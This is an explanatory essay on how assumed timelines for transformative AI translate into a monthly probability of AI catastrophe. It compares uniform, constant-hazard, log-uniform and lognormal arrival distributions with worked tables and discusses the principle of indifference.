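# How the assumed timing of transformative AI changes the monthly probability of catastrophe

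## What a monthly risk estimate measures

A monthly risk estimate is the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe in a particular month. AI forecasters rarely state this figure. They usually give a date by which very powerful AI is as likely as not to exist, and a probability that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The monthly figure matters partly because some proposals for regulation use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run per month, for example at 1%.

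Forecasters normally quote the chance that transformative AI arrives by some date and the chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe, but these two numbers do not determine the risk for next month. Suppose two forecasters agree that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and that its arrival would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first expects a breakthrough soon and puts 20 of those 50 percentage points in the next twelve months. The second expects the necessary breakthroughs to take years and puts only 2 points there. If both spread the year's probability evenly over its months, and any catastrophe would immediately follow arrival, the first forecaster's risk for next month is about 1 in 600 and the second's is about 1 in 6,000.

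### What arrives, and why its date is blurred

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress or by being able to take over the world if misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This definition follows Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, who described systems that meet both conditions in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He chose this threshold because it marks the deadline for aligning AI with the goals people intend.

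The term "transformative AI" is about ten years old. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used it to mean future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*). According to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who met this definition misunderstood it. It reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. The first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious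 what it would mean for advances in AI to trigger change of that size.

Catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Gan defines it more narrowly, as the irreversible loss of human control.

A vague threshold weakens a claim about a single month much more than a claim such as "probably before 2050". Ord's two tests may be met at different times, because an AI could become able to seize power while the pace of research still looked ordinary. He also expects a lag of six months to twenty years, depending on the job, between a highly intelligent system in a data centre and one that can do senior jobs. Two observers of the same events, one watching for the capability and the other for its effects, might therefore date the arrival years apart. A probability for March 2030 applies to only one reading of the threshold, and it is safest to treat it as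 a rate that holds over the surrounding year or so rather than as specific to that month.

The probability of arrival and the probability of catastrophe must also refer to the same kind of AI. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post, warned of a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) would arrive within the year, then discussed the danger of extinction. A commenter objected that a system could meet the criteria in the forecasting questions behind such figures without threatening anyone. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, requires a single system that passes a form of the Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, and learns an old video game. The poster replied that a system with all those abilities would be general enough to do AI research too. Multiplying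 the probability that a system passes those tests by the danger from an AI that can take over the world is valid only if passing them more or less guarantees the arrival of such an AI.

### Four ways to state one forecast

An arrival distribution assigns a probability to each date on which transformative AI might arrive, and to the possibility that it never does. The table shows an invented example with four periods, which could be months, years or decades.

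| Period | Arrival probability | Cumulative probability at the end | Survival probability at the start | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10/100 = 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 90% | 30/90 = 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20/60 = 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40/40 = 100% |

The arrival probability is the chance, judged from today, that transformative AI arrives in a given period. Adding these chances from the first period onward gives the cumulative probability, the chance that it has arrived by the end of the period. The survival probability is the chance that it has not arrived by a given date, here the start of the period. The term "survival" comes from medical statistics, where the event is usually a death.

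The hazard is the chance that arrival falls in a given period if it has not happened before. In his Princeton lecture notes, *Discrete Time Models*, Rodríguez defines it as the probability of arrival in that period divided by the probability of no earlier arrival. His example is the number of menstrual cycles a couple takes to conceive. The hazard for the third cycle is the share who conceive in that cycle among couples who did not conceive in the first two. It is larger than the share of all couples who conceive in the third cycle, because it excludes those who conceived earlier from the total.

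As of today, the probability that transformative AI arrives in the third period of the table is 20%. The probability of reaching that period without an arrival is 60%, so the hazard for anyone who reaches it is 20/60, or one third. The second period has the same hazard, although its arrival probability is higher, at 30%. The hazard in the fourth period is 100% only because this forecast assigns no probability to transformative AI never arriving.

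One can also calculate survival from the hazards. The chance of reaching the fourth period is the chance of surviving each of the first three, multiplied together: 0.9 × 2/3 × 2/3, which is the 40% in the survival column. Adding hazards overstates the total probability, and the four in the table add up to more than 170%. The difference is slight when hazards are small. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month for a year produces a total probability of about 11%, while addition gives 12%.

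People do mix up these columns. In the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one participant argued that the probability of AGI grows exponentially and proposed 10% for 2030, 50% for 2035 and 99% for 2040. Another asked which probability he meant, since a cumulative probability can't exceed 100% and so can't keep growing exponentially. The first then claimed that cumulative risk is exponential even if the probability in each period is constant. This is wrong, because equal arrival probabilities make the cumulative probability rise in a straight line.

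### Mode, median, mean and percentile

A forecaster with the distribution in the table could give several valid answers to "when?" The mode, the single most likely period, is the fourth. The median, or 50th percentile, is where the cumulative probability passes 50%, which happens in the third period. The 10th percentile, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, is the end of the first period. The mean, the average of the period numbers weighted by their probabilities, is 2.9.

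*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short forum note, points out that people announce a "two-year timeline" without specifying which of these they have in mind. Its author guesses that most use the median, since several well-known forecasts and surveys explicitly do. The mean has a serious defect, because any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite or undefined. If 5 of the fourth period's 40 percentage points moved to "never", the mode and the median would stay the same, but the mean would no longer be finite. The note mentions that a conditional mean, which averages only over the cases in which AGI arrives, avoids this problem.

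A median waiting time can reveal little about the chance of a much longer wait. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models the wait for runaway growth when it is uncertain how strongly research progress feeds on itself. With one illustrative spread of values, the median wait is 17.3 months among cases where runaway growth happens, but 15% of those cases take more than five years and 7.4% take more than ten. The tail thins so slowly that the mean is infinite. The paper does not present these figures as a forecast of actual AI development.

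A milder form of the problem appears in an old survey of experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), in which the earliest year on offer was 2012. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean answer 2081, because a minority of very late dates dragged the average out by four decades. (This is an average over people, each giving one date, and not over a single person's distribution, but the arithmetic is the same.)

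Which date to headline can also be a policy choice. *AI Risk timelines* proposes replacing the median with the 10th percentile as the date people quote and plan by, arguing that a 10% chance of something so dangerous is already too high. That may be a sensible rule for setting deadlines, but it doesn't give a monthly risk. Any percentile fixes only one point on the cumulative curve, and the probability for a given month depends on how much the curve rises during that month.

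### From arrival to catastrophe

The conditional catastrophe risk is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, given that transformative AI arrives at a stated date. If the catastrophe follows arrival at once, then for any month:

**monthly catastrophe probability = monthly arrival probability × conditional catastrophe risk**

If the conditional risk is 10%, the probability of catastrophe in the table's third period, judged from today, is 20% × 10%, or 2%. The formula is more complicated if the danger depends on when transformative AI arrives, or if there is a delay between arrival and catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes such a delay, spreading the danger over an 18-month takeoff in a model with illustrative numbers.

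The formula also covers only catastrophes that happen after transformative AI arrives. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that increasingly capable AI systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or general reasoning. The definition of transformative AI includes any AI that could take over, whether or not it reasons like a person, but it misses weaker systems that help cause extinction in some other way. Anyone who takes this risk seriously has to estimate its probability separately and add it to the formula's result.

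### Two different risks for the same month

"The risk in March 2030" can mean the risk as estimated today, or the risk in that month if transformative AI has not arrived by then. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in this subject. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before March 2030, a 1% chance that it arrives during that month, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The risk as estimated today is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. If transformative AI has not arrived when March 2030 begins, the chance that it arrives that month, called the hazard, is 1% divided by the 70% chance of no earlier arrival, or 1.43%. The risk is then 10% of 1.43%, or 0.143%.

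Both figures are correct. Monthly risks as seen today can be added up to give the total risk over five years. The conditional figure is what a forecaster would state on 1 March 2030 if they had learned nothing in the meantime except that transformative AI had not arrived. It is never smaller than the figure as seen today, because it is that figure divided by a number no greater than one. The gap can be large, as in the table's fourth period, where the arrival probability is 40% and the hazard is 100%.

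Most published forecasts are already conditional on the event not having happened by the time of the forecast. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* says that its distribution accounts for the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, a guide to that work, writes the condition explicitly as P(AGI next year | no AGI yet), where the vertical bar means "given". A reader who copies a probability from an old forecast without updating this condition is using the survival probability for an earlier date.

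"Nothing has happened" is ambiguous. It may mean that no transformative AI has arrived, or only that no catastrophe has occurred, in which case the AI may have arrived safely. In the table, with a conditional risk of 10%, the catastrophe probability for the third period is 3.3% if no AI has arrived by then. If we know only that no catastrophe has occurred, it is about 2.1%, because the first two periods carried only a 4% chance of one. Gan uses the second condition, defining the monthly hazard as the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. His model also starts only once there is an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering. A hazard of 1% a month in his model therefore applies only after that milestone, and using it to estimate next month's risk requires first estimating how likely it is that the milestone will have been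 passed.

### The running example

The running example assumes a median arrival 60 months from now and a conditional catastrophe risk of 10%. Both numbers are illustrative.

The 10% figure is similar to some published estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI this century, along with expert surveys that gave 18% and 5%. Ord's estimate measures something slightly different because it covers a whole century and already allows for the possibility that no such AI appears. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan borrows, gives a much higher probability of catastrophe, 75% over a takeoff at full speed. Because the formula is a simple multiplication, a reader who prefers 50% to 10% can multiply every monthly catastrophe probability by five.

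Assume that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the first 60 months and that, whenever it arrives, it has a 10% chance of causing an immediate catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe in those 60 months is then 50% × 10%, or 5%. The shape of the arrival distribution doesn't change this total, but it determines how the 5% is divided among the months, including how much falls in the next month.

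## The simplest estimate: every month equally likely

The simplest way to turn a median arrival date into a monthly risk is to give every month the same chance. In the running example, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 60 months, so each of those months gets 50% ÷ 60, or 0.83%. If later months get the same share, the total reaches 100% at month 120, and the months after that have zero probability. This is a uniform distribution. Multiplying 0.83% by the conditional catastrophe risk of 10% gives a monthly catastrophe probability of 0.083%, or 1 in 1,200. That adds up to 1% over any one of the ten years and 10% over all ten.

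### Why the danger rises for anyone still waiting

Judged from today, month 111 is no more dangerous than next month. But if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the start of month 111, the forecast leaves only ten months in which it can arrive, so the estimated risk for each of those months is higher than it is today.

When month k begins, k − 1 months have passed and 121 − k of the original 120 remain. The chance of getting that far without an arrival is (121 − k)/120. Dividing the month's arrival probability by this survival probability gives the hazard:

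**hazard in month k = (1/120) ÷ ((121 − k)/120) = 1/(121 − k)**

The hazard is 0.83% in month 1, about 1.6% in month 60, 10% in month 111 and 100% in month 120. The risk of catastrophe for someone who reaches those months is a tenth of each figure, so it rises from 0.083% to 10%. William & Mary's reference sheet *Uniform distribution* gives the continuous-time equivalent, a hazard of 1/(b − x) at time x, where b is the end date.

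This increase doesn't reflect any change in AI. The forecaster has ruled out every date after month 120, so each month that passes without an arrival squeezes the full 100% into fewer months. (A real forecaster in month 111 would probably start to doubt the end date instead.)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Example Application 8* (2008), an exercise for engineering students, describes a used-car dealer who overlooks this effect. He is selling a car that has done 50,000 miles, and cars of its type have lifetimes spread uniformly between 0 and 150,000 miles. He tells the buyer that the car is as good as new because it is as likely to fail in the next 50,000 miles as it was in the first 50,000. Those two chances are equal only for a new car, which has a one in three chance of failing in each 50,000-mile stretch. This car has survived the first stretch and has at most 100,000 miles left, so its chance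 of failing in the next 50,000 is one in two.

### A constant monthly chance is a different model

"Equally likely every month" can also mean that the chance of arrival in the coming month stays the same for as long as arrival has not happened. This constant hazard produces an exponential distribution, or a geometric distribution when time is counted in whole months. The dealer would be right only in this case. As MIT OpenCourseWare shows, a used item with an exponential lifetime has the same distribution of remaining life as a new one.

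To match the running example, the hazard h must leave a 50% chance of no arrival after 60 months. The chance of surviving 60 months in a row is (1 − h)^60, so:

**(1 − h)^60 = 0.5, which gives h = 1 − 0.5^(1/60) = 1.15%**

The catastrophe risk for next month is then 0.115%, compared with 0.083% under the uniform distribution. The chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year is 12.9%, compared with 10%. Although the hazard is constant, the probability of arrival in a given month, as judged today, falls from 1.15% in month 1 to 0.58% in month 60 and 0.29% in month 120, because transformative AI can first arrive in a later month only if it hasn't arrived already. There is a 25% chance that it arrives after month 120, which the uniform distribution rules out.

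If a total probability P is spread uniformly over n months, the probability of arrival in each month is P/n. A constant hazard, which is the chance of arrival in a month given that it hasn't happened yet, must be 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) to give the same total. A forecaster can accidentally confuse the two by dividing 50% by 60 months and using the result, 0.83%, as a constant hazard. That lowers the chance of arrival within 60 months to 39.5% and moves the median to month 83.

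The two models also suit different kinds of event. William & Mary gives the position of the puncture on a flat tyre as a good example of a uniform distribution. The tyre is already flat, so the hole must be somewhere on it, and it is equally likely to be anywhere. A constant hazard suits an event that could happen at any moment and has no deadline, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Transformative AI has no known deadline, so it is less like the puncture.

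### The case for treating months alike

The main argument for a uniform distribution is that we have no reason to favour one month over another. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, although he was "no friend" of it according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). According to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), if exactly one of k alternatives must be true and nothing we know makes any of them more plausible than the others, each has probability 1/k. With 120 months, each gets 1/120.

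The rule works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, your chance of picking the right door is surely one in three. Critics object that the rule derives information from ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders reply that assigning unequal probabilities would imply knowledge we don't have.

A uniform estimate is also easy to check. It needs only an end date and one division, so a reader who disagrees can see which number to change. Its errors are small over short periods. Suppose the constant-hazard model is true and a forecaster spreads its first-year total of 12.9% evenly over twelve months, at 1.08% each. The true figures fall from 1.15% to 1.01%, so no month is off by more than 7%. The errors are much larger over ten years. Spreading the ten-year total of 75% evenly gives 0.63% a month, about half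 the true figure for the first month and more than double the figure for the last.

However, having no reason to favour one month is also compatible with a constant hazard, where the probability of catastrophe is the same each month if it hasn't already happened. In a 2011 forum thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, one commenter used a constant hazard to represent the belief that disaster could strike at any time and that "we have no reason to expect one time over another". This reading is at least as natural as a uniform distribution, and it makes the risk for next month almost 40% higher.

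Most forecasters also think they have reasons to favour some dates. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, where people posted curves they had drawn with an online tool, one participant's link led to a uniform distribution, and someone replied "guessing you didn't mean that!" Another commenter argued that the evidence about AI made arrival in the next few months or years less likely, so the curve should have a bump at some later date. That evidence may have changed since, but people already had some. The answers to *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* included gamma, log-normal and several longer-tailed distributions, and nobody proposed a uniform one.

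### The end date does much of the work

Suppose someone believes only that transformative AI will arrive "some time in the next ten years" and so assigns an equal probability to each of the 120 months. If they had said twenty years, both monthly probabilities would have been halved, to 0.42% for arrival and 0.042% for catastrophe. Few people could justify choosing ten years over twelve or fifteen.

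The end date matters less to a forecaster who starts from a median. The median of 60 months fixes the probability of arrival in the first five years at 50%, so the end date affects only what comes after. Spreading the other 50% over the following 180 months instead of 60 would keep the monthly arrival probability at 0.83% for the first five years and lower it to 0.28% for the next fifteen.

The cut-off is hard to believe wherever the end date falls. In the running example, the uniform distribution gives month 120 the same chance as next month but gives month 121 no chance. It also breaks a condition of the principle of indifference, which requires that exactly one of the alternatives be true, because transformative AI could arrive after month 120 or never.

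Reserving some probability for "never" reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One participant in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* spread a 90% chance of AI evenly over the years 2000 to 2100 and left 10% for the possibility that nobody can build it. In that model the hazard in the last year is about 8% instead of 100%. If the running example keeps its median of 60 months and puts 10% on "never", the monthly 0.83% adds up to the full 90% by the end of month 108. The hazard reaches 7.7% in that month and then drops to zero, and it is hard to think of anything in AI research that would behave this way.

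### Uniform over what?

An even spread over months is not an even spread over other measures of the same wait. Someone who has no idea whether transformative AI is months or decades away might think in ratios, and consider a wait of 6 to 12 months as likely as one of 12 to 24 months or of 300 to 600 months. This is a uniform distribution over the logarithm of time. If it runs from 6 to 600 months, its median is also 60, because 60 is ten times 6 and a tenth of 600. The arrival probability per month at time t is:

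**1 ÷ (t × ln 100), or about 0.217/t**

That gives about 1.8% at month 12 and 0.18% at month 120. Months 1 to 6 have no probability at all.

| Arrival probability, judged from today | Uniform over months | Constant hazard | Uniform over log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.83% | 1.15% | 0% |
| Month 12 | 0.83% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Month 60 | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.36% |
| Month 120 | 0.83% | 0.29% | 0.18% |
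| Whole first year | 10% | 12.9% | 15% |
| After month 120 | 0% | 25% | 35% |

All three columns have the same median. The catastrophe probability at month 12 is 0.083% in the first column and 0.18% in the last.

Statisticians have a reason to take the logarithmic version seriously. Course notes from the University of Helsinki derive that a starting distribution should be flat in the logarithm for a "scale parameter", a quantity that sets the size of other quantities, such as the typical length of a wait. But such a distribution cannot add up to 100% without limits at both ends, so the forecaster must again choose end points, and the choice greatly changes the monthly probabilities. Running it from 1 month to 3,600 months keeps the median at 60 but cuts the figure at month 12 from 1.8% to 1.0% and puts 8.5% on the second month.

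Speed is another possible measure. The philosopher of science Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, uses the colour of light to show what goes wrong when two measures are inversely related. If every wavelength of visible light is equally likely, the band from 400 to 500 nanometres is as probable as the band from 600 to 700. But the first band covers more than twice the range of frequencies, so it is more than twice as probable if every frequency is equally likely.

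Waiting time and the speed of research are related in the same way. Suppose the remaining work would take 60 months at some reference speed, and every speed from zero to twice that is equally likely. The median wait is still 60 months, but arrival in the first 30 months is now impossible, and a quarter of the probability lies beyond month 120. Two forecasters who feel equally ignorant may therefore get very different risks for next month if one treats every research speed as equally likely and the other treats every arrival month as equally likely.

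### Replies on behalf of indifference

Philosophers have argued over this problem since the 1880s, when the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if all angles of the chord are equally likely, 1/2 if all distances from the centre are equally likely, and 1/4 if all positions of its midpoint are equally likely. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

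One suggested repair is to apply indifference only to the most finely divided list of possibilities. This avoids some crude errors, such as giving each year a 50% chance because AI will either arrive that year or not, which adds up to 150% over three years. Norton makes the same point with the unknown colour of a book cover. But he points out that a continuous quantity has no finest division. Months can be divided into days, days into hours, and so on without end, and dividing them further gives no reason to count equal lengths of time rather than equal ratios, or the reverse.

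The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more ambitious repair, requiring forecasters to give the same probabilities to any two problems they know the same things about. Sometimes only one distribution meets this requirement. For instance, if switching from months to years really left the forecasting problem unchanged, the requirement would favour the logarithmic scale. Jaynes thought his method also solved Bertrand's problem, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that the answer still depends on how one selects the chord.

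*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends indifference by applying it only at the level where the random choice is made, which yields a single answer. That is reasonable for chords, since one can specify how somebody draws them. To do the same for transformative AI, a forecaster would need to know what process determines the arrival date, and could then use that knowledge directly instead of appealing to ignorance.

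Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, is more pessimistic. He argues that indifference over a continuous quantity makes sense only given a measure, which is a rule for deciding which sets of possibilities are the same size. He examines the two ways of resolving the paradox. He thinks the first, splitting Bertrand's question into several clear ones, has been refuted, and he sees no reason to expect success from the second, showing that the question was clear all along. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference can narrow down the possible distributions but need not pick one, and it is compatible with any answer to Bertrand's question from 0 to 1.

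Some recent defenders keep the principle as a rule for comparing outcomes. *Principles of Indifference* (2019) restates it in terms of which outcomes a person should be more confident in, and argues that one version is consistent. A forecaster could accept such a rule and still have no probability for next month. Norton keeps only the idea that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that ignorance must be represented by probabilities. Other critics would replace the single number with a range.

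A range is the most useful of these suggestions for someone who has to produce an estimate. They might report that the catastrophe probability at month 12 is between 0.08% and 0.18%, depending on the scale. The objections show only that ignorance can't justify a uniform distribution, not that the distribution is wrong. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) similarly holds that a uniform distribution is far from representing ignorance but may still be a reasonable choice in many cases. Whether it is reasonable here depends on what we know about AI and how accurate the estimate needs to be.

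### When the shortcut is good enough

Dividing evenly works best over a short window whose total probability is already known. One way to test a window is to calculate the arrival probability for each month under other distributions that seem plausible. If the highest monthly probability under a distribution is no more than 1.2 times the lowest, the average is within 20% of every month's probability. The first year passes this test under a constant hazard, where the ratio is 1.14. It fails under the logarithmic distribution, which has six months of zero probability followed by one of more than 3%. The sixth year passes under both.

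The shortcut is much less reliable for the hazard, because an arbitrary end date raises the hazard long before that date. In the running example, the uniform distribution's hazard overtakes the constant 1.15% in month 34 and is more than double it by month 78. Dividing is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk in year seven, given that nothing has arrived by then.

For next month, the uniform and constant-hazard models give catastrophe probabilities of 0.083% and 0.115%, a small difference compared with the disagreement over the conditional catastrophe risk. Dividing is therefore good enough for a forecaster who has a median and no particular view about the coming year. A forecaster who does have such a view should use it. The two forecasters described at the start put next month's risk at 1 in 600 and 1 in 6,000. Dividing by 60 would give both of them 1 in 1,200, which is half the first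 forecaster's figure and five times the second's.

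## The same estimate with a skewed distribution

Forecasters often expect the chance of arrival to rise to a peak and then decline over later decades. One participant in *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, whose median was around 2030, described a curve that peaks a bit earlier and then has "a long tapering tail". Such a distribution is right-skewed, with most of the probability early and the most likely date before the median. The lognormal is the usual choice for this shape. In the running example, a lognormal can cut next month's risk to about 1/400 of the uniform figure, even though both distributions give a 50% chance of arrival within 60 months.

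### Building a lognormal

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). The bell curve is symmetric, and equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than double it. The lognormal tapers off in both directions, so it has no end points to choose, unlike the uniform distribution over log time.

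It needs a median and a width. The width, written σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. With σ = 1, there is a 68% chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.72 of the median, which here means between 22 and 163 months. The cumulative probability of arrival by month t is:

**F(t) = Φ(ln(t/60) ÷ σ)**

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For month 120 with σ = 1, the logarithm of 120/60 is 0.693, and 75.59% of the bell curve lies below that value. The same calculation for month 119 gives 75.33%. The difference, 0.26%, is the arrival probability for month 120. Multiplying it by the conditional catastrophe risk of 10% gives a monthly catastrophe probability of 0.026%.

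The most likely month comes from the slope of F, which is the arrival probability per month at time t:

**f(t) = φ(ln(t/60) ÷ σ) ÷ (σt)**

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. It is greatest at the median, but dividing by t favours earlier dates, so the peak comes before the median. At the peak, the derivative of ln f with respect to ln t is zero:

**−ln(t/60)/σ² − 1 = 0, which gives mode = 60 × e^(−σ²)**

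With σ = 1, the mode is 60/2.718, or about month 22. The formula divides by t because each extra month is a larger proportional increase early on than later. One more month lengthens a 22-month wait by 4.5% but a 60-month wait by only 1.7%.

| Month | Arrival probability, judged from today | Hazard | Catastrophe probability, judged from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 6 | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.042% |
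| 12 | 0.89% | 0.93% | 0.089% |
| 22 | 1.10% | 1.28% | 0.110% |
| 37 | 0.97% | 1.39% | 0.097% |
| 60 | 0.67% | 1.32% | 0.067% |
| 120 | 0.26% | 1.07% | 0.026% |

### Three distributions with one median

The next table compares this lognormal with the uniform distribution and the constant hazard. All three have a median of 60 months. The catastrophe probability is a tenth of each entry.

| Probability of arrival | Uniform | Constant hazard | Lognormal, σ = 1 |
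|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.83% | 1.15% | 0.002% |
| Year 1 | 10% | 12.9% | 5.4% |
| Year 2 | 10% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Year 10 | 10% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Year 10, if nothing has arrived in the first nine | 100% | 12.9% | 12.3% |
| After year 10 | 0% | 25% | 24.4% |

A forecaster who switches from the uniform distribution to this lognormal should roughly halve the risk they report for the coming year and raise the risk for the year after by a quarter. The lognormal gives a higher arrival probability than the uniform distribution from month 12 to month 46 and a lower one in every other month up to month 120.

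The lognormal and the constant hazard give almost the same monthly risk for year 10, whether it is estimated today or in year 10 if transformative AI has not yet arrived. The two models differ clearly only near the start, so the choice between them matters a great deal for next month's risk.

### The hazard peaks later than the arrival probability

Under this lognormal, transformative AI is most likely to arrive around month 22, but the hazard keeps rising until about month 37, when it reaches 1.4% a month. The hazard is the probability of arrival in a given month divided by the probability of no earlier arrival. Between months 22 and 37, the arrival probability falls by about 12%, but the probability of no earlier arrival falls by more than 18%, so the hazard rises.

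The riskiest month is therefore around month 22 as judged today, but around month 37 for people still waiting. The lognormal's hazard is almost constant around that second peak, staying between 1.3% and 1.4% from month 24 to month 60.

After its peak the hazard falls slowly, and it is still about 0.4% a month after 50 years without an arrival. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, argued that some published plots of this curve were wrong or misleading, and pointed out that the hazard always begins at zero, rises to a maximum and then declines very slowly to zero. The start at zero is easy to miss when σ is large, because the whole rise may take place within a few weeks.

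### The width can reverse the result

The choice of σ = 1 is as much an assumption as the end date of a uniform distribution. The next table keeps the median at 60 months and varies only the width.

| σ | 10th to 90th percentile, in months | Arrival in month 1 | Arrival in year 1 | Arrival probability peaks at month | Hazard peaks at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 to 114 | almost 0 | 0.06% | 47 | 106 (3.1%) |
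| 1 | 17 to 216 | 0.002% | 5.4% | 22 | 37 (1.4%) |
| 1.5 | 9 to 410 | 0.32% | 14.2% | 6 | 8 (1.5%) |
| 2 | 5 to 779 | 2.0% | 21.0% | 1 | 1 (2.5%) |

With σ = 1.5, the risk for next month is less than half the uniform figure, but the risk for the next twelve months is higher than under either the uniform distribution or the constant hazard. With σ = 2, even next month's risk is more than double the uniform figure. Two forecasters who use lognormals with the same median could therefore disagree about next month's risk by a factor of a thousand if they choose different values of σ.

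Widening the distribution moves probability away from the median in both directions. The early side spans little time, so the probability moved there is concentrated in the first months. ReliaSoft's *The Lognormal Distribution*, a reference page for reliability engineers, says that when σ is well above 1, the curve rises very sharply near zero, peaks early and then drops much like an exponential.

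Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to hold a broad distribution over dates instead of picking the short or the long side. Widening the distribution while keeping the same median raises both the risk in the next few months and the chance that transformative AI takes decades. Forecasters can use the second column of the table to check whether a width fits their beliefs. For example, a 10% chance of arrival within nine months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 34 years correspond to a σ of about 1.5.

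### What to hold equal in a comparison

All the comparisons so far used distributions with the same median. Matching them on something else can change their order. The next table gives the chance of arrival in the first year when the three distributions share a median, a mean or a ten-year total. The lognormal has σ = 1 throughout.

| What the three share | Uniform | Constant hazard | Lognormal |
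|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 60 months | 10% | 12.9% | 5.4% |
| Mean of 60 months | 10% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| 75% chance of arrival within ten years | 7.5% | 12.9% | 5.2% |

The lognormal has about half as much risk in the first year as the uniform distribution if they have the same median, but a third more if they have the same mean. This is because the lognormal's long tail pulls its mean above its median, so a median of 60 months gives a mean of 99. Lowering the mean to 60 months requires shortening the median to 36, which moves a lot of probability into the first year.

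Anyone who claims that a skewed curve raises or lowers the near-term risk therefore needs to specify what stays fixed. The median is usually the best choice, because forecasters tend to state it and, unlike the mean, it stays finite when there is a small probability that transformative AI never arrives. The ten-year total suits someone who trusts a forecast for the decade and is unsure only about the timing within it.

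### Most of the probability late

A left-skewed distribution has most of its probability late and a thin tail of early dates. For a simple example, let the monthly arrival probability rise in a straight line from zero until the total reaches 100%. To put the median at 60 months, the cumulative probability must be:

**F(t) = t²/7,200**

This gives a 2% chance of arrival in the first year, 6% in the second and 18% in the fifth, and the cumulative chance reaches 100% just before the end of month 85. The probability of catastrophe rises from 0.2% in the first year to 1.8% in the fifth. If four years pass without an arrival, the chance of arrival in the fifth is 18% divided by the remaining 68%, or about 26%.

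The chance of arrival next month is 1/7,200, or 0.014%. That is about seven times the chance under the lognormal with σ = 1, although the lognormal puts more than twice as much probability on the first year. So a tiny risk for next month doesn't show whether a forecast is skewed toward early or late arrival. The cut-off in month 85 is as artificial as the uniform distribution's. A forecaster who wants a late peak without a cut-off can use a Weibull distribution.

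### Gamma and Weibull curves

The gamma and Weibull distributions are the main alternatives to the lognormal. Each has a scale, which sets the typical wait, and a shape, which sets how the hazard changes. Both have a constant hazard when the shape is 1 (Rodríguez, *Parametric Survival Models*, 2001). With a shape above 1, the gamma's hazard rises from zero towards a ceiling, while the Weibull's keeps rising without limit. The lognormal is the only one of the three whose hazard rises and then falls.

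Each curve also has a natural interpretation. The gamma describes the wait for several events in a row, each with the same constant hazard. If transformative AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each takes 36 months on average, the median wait is about 60 months. The risk for next month is only about 0.04%, because both breakthroughs would have to come within the month. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, the Weibull can describe a system that fails as soon as the first of many competing processes reaches a critical level. The lognormal can describe damage that grows in proportion to the damage already present.

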